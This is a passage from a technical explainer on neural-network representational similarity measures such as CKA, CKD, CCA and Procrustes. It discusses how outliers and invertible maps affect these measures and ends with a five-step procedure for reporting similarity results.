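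Outliers affect CKD differently from CKA. If both layers displace the same inputs equally far, after dividing by the number of neurons, both matrices gain the same term. This term cancels in K − L, so the shared outliers don't make the layers look more alike. If only one layer displaces a group of inputs, CKD keeps growing with the square of the displacement.

Outliers weaken the variance bound too. Its constant depends on the fourth power of the neurons' responses to the input that produces the largest ones. An input that produces responses 25 times as large as any other's raises that fourth power by a factor of about 390,000. The bound is then of little practical use, though the actual error may be much smaller.

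CKD also depends on scale. If we double every activation in a layer, CKA between the original and doubled activations is 1, but CKD treats them as different. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that this may be undesirable. They don't present CKD as generally better than other measures, and they recommend using several together.

### Which changes a measure should ignore

No choice of weighting avoids the problem of invertible linear maps. The next layer can undo any such map, so we might want a measure that ignores them all, but Kornblith and colleagues proved that such a measure gives every full-rank layer the same score once there are at least as many neurons as inputs. Any measure that distinguishes those layers must respond to some invertible maps, so applying one of them and undoing it in the next layer can change the score without changing the network's function.

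The table illustrates both points with a layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons. It gives the similarity between the original layer and the same layer after one neuron is rescaled.

| Measure | One neuron × 10 | One neuron × 100 | Can distinguish layers with more neurons than inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.20 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.77 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Shape metric with α = 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.29 | Yes |
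| CCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | No |
| CKA after dividing each neuron by its standard deviation | 1.00 | 1.00 | Yes |

The third row uses units in which an ordinary neuron has a singular value of 1. Procrustes falls as far with a factor of about 100 as CKA does with a factor of 10. It is harder to manipulate, but both scores approach 0.10 as the factor grows.

The correction in the last row makes CKA unaffected by rescaling individual neurons without making it unaffected by every invertible map, but rotating a layer can now change the score. For example, the two neurons in the four-input layer X from the first section have variances of 4 and 1. Ordinary CKA between X and a copy rotated by 45 degrees is 1. After we divide each neuron by its standard deviation in both versions, CKA is 0.86, because the rotated neurons are correlated and the original ones aren't. Dividing by the standard deviation also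 gives a neuron that barely responds as much weight as any other, and it doesn't correct for duplicated neurons.

Whether a similarity measure should ignore more maps depends on the comparison. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* repeats an objection by Thompson and colleagues (2019) that batch normalization applies an invertible linear map yet changes how a network behaves. Stretching a representation changes the network's outputs unless later layers compensate for it.

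The choice of measure should therefore depend on the claim. CCA is reasonable for testing whether two layers contain the same linearly readable information, provided there are many more inputs than neurons. Procrustes or CKA is more suitable if the scale of each direction matters, for example because a downstream readout can't use large weights.

### A reporting procedure

Davari and colleagues advise researchers to use several measures and to interpret each result in terms of the kind of similarity that measure quantifies. The checks below apply this advice. The example used to show what they can detect has two nearly unrelated layers with a debiased CKA of 0.91. In both layers, the same ten of the 1,000 inputs are displaced in a shared direction by 8 times the typical norm.

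1. **Plot the component variances of both layers**, along with the lengths of the activation vectors. In the example, one component holds 39% of the variance, which may not look alarming, but it makes up 91% of Σλ². The second number is the one that matters for CKA.
2. **Recompute the score without the most extreme inputs, and separately without the top components.** Fix the cutoffs before looking at the results, and report the original score beside the new ones. Leaving out the ten inputs lowers the score from 0.91 to 0.10. The claim that the layers are similar then applies to 1% of the data.
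3. **Give a null value.** Shuffle the rows of one table many times and report the scores, and add untrained networks if the claim is about learning. This check would not have revealed the outliers, because shuffled scores would be near 0 and 0.91 would look highly significant.
4. **Add a measure with different invariances.** Procrustes and CKA ignore the same rotations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between CKA and a nearest-neighbour score. In the example, the ten shared outliers raise the neighbour score by less than 0.01. For claims about which features two networks share, a single score for the whole layer isn't enough. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, compare individual learned features instead.
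5. **Test the behaviour that the claim is about.** If the claim is that some layers are redundant, delete them and measure the accuracy. If it is that two models make the same decisions, count the inputs on which their outputs agree. For a claim that fine-tuning removed some information, train a probe for that information before and after.
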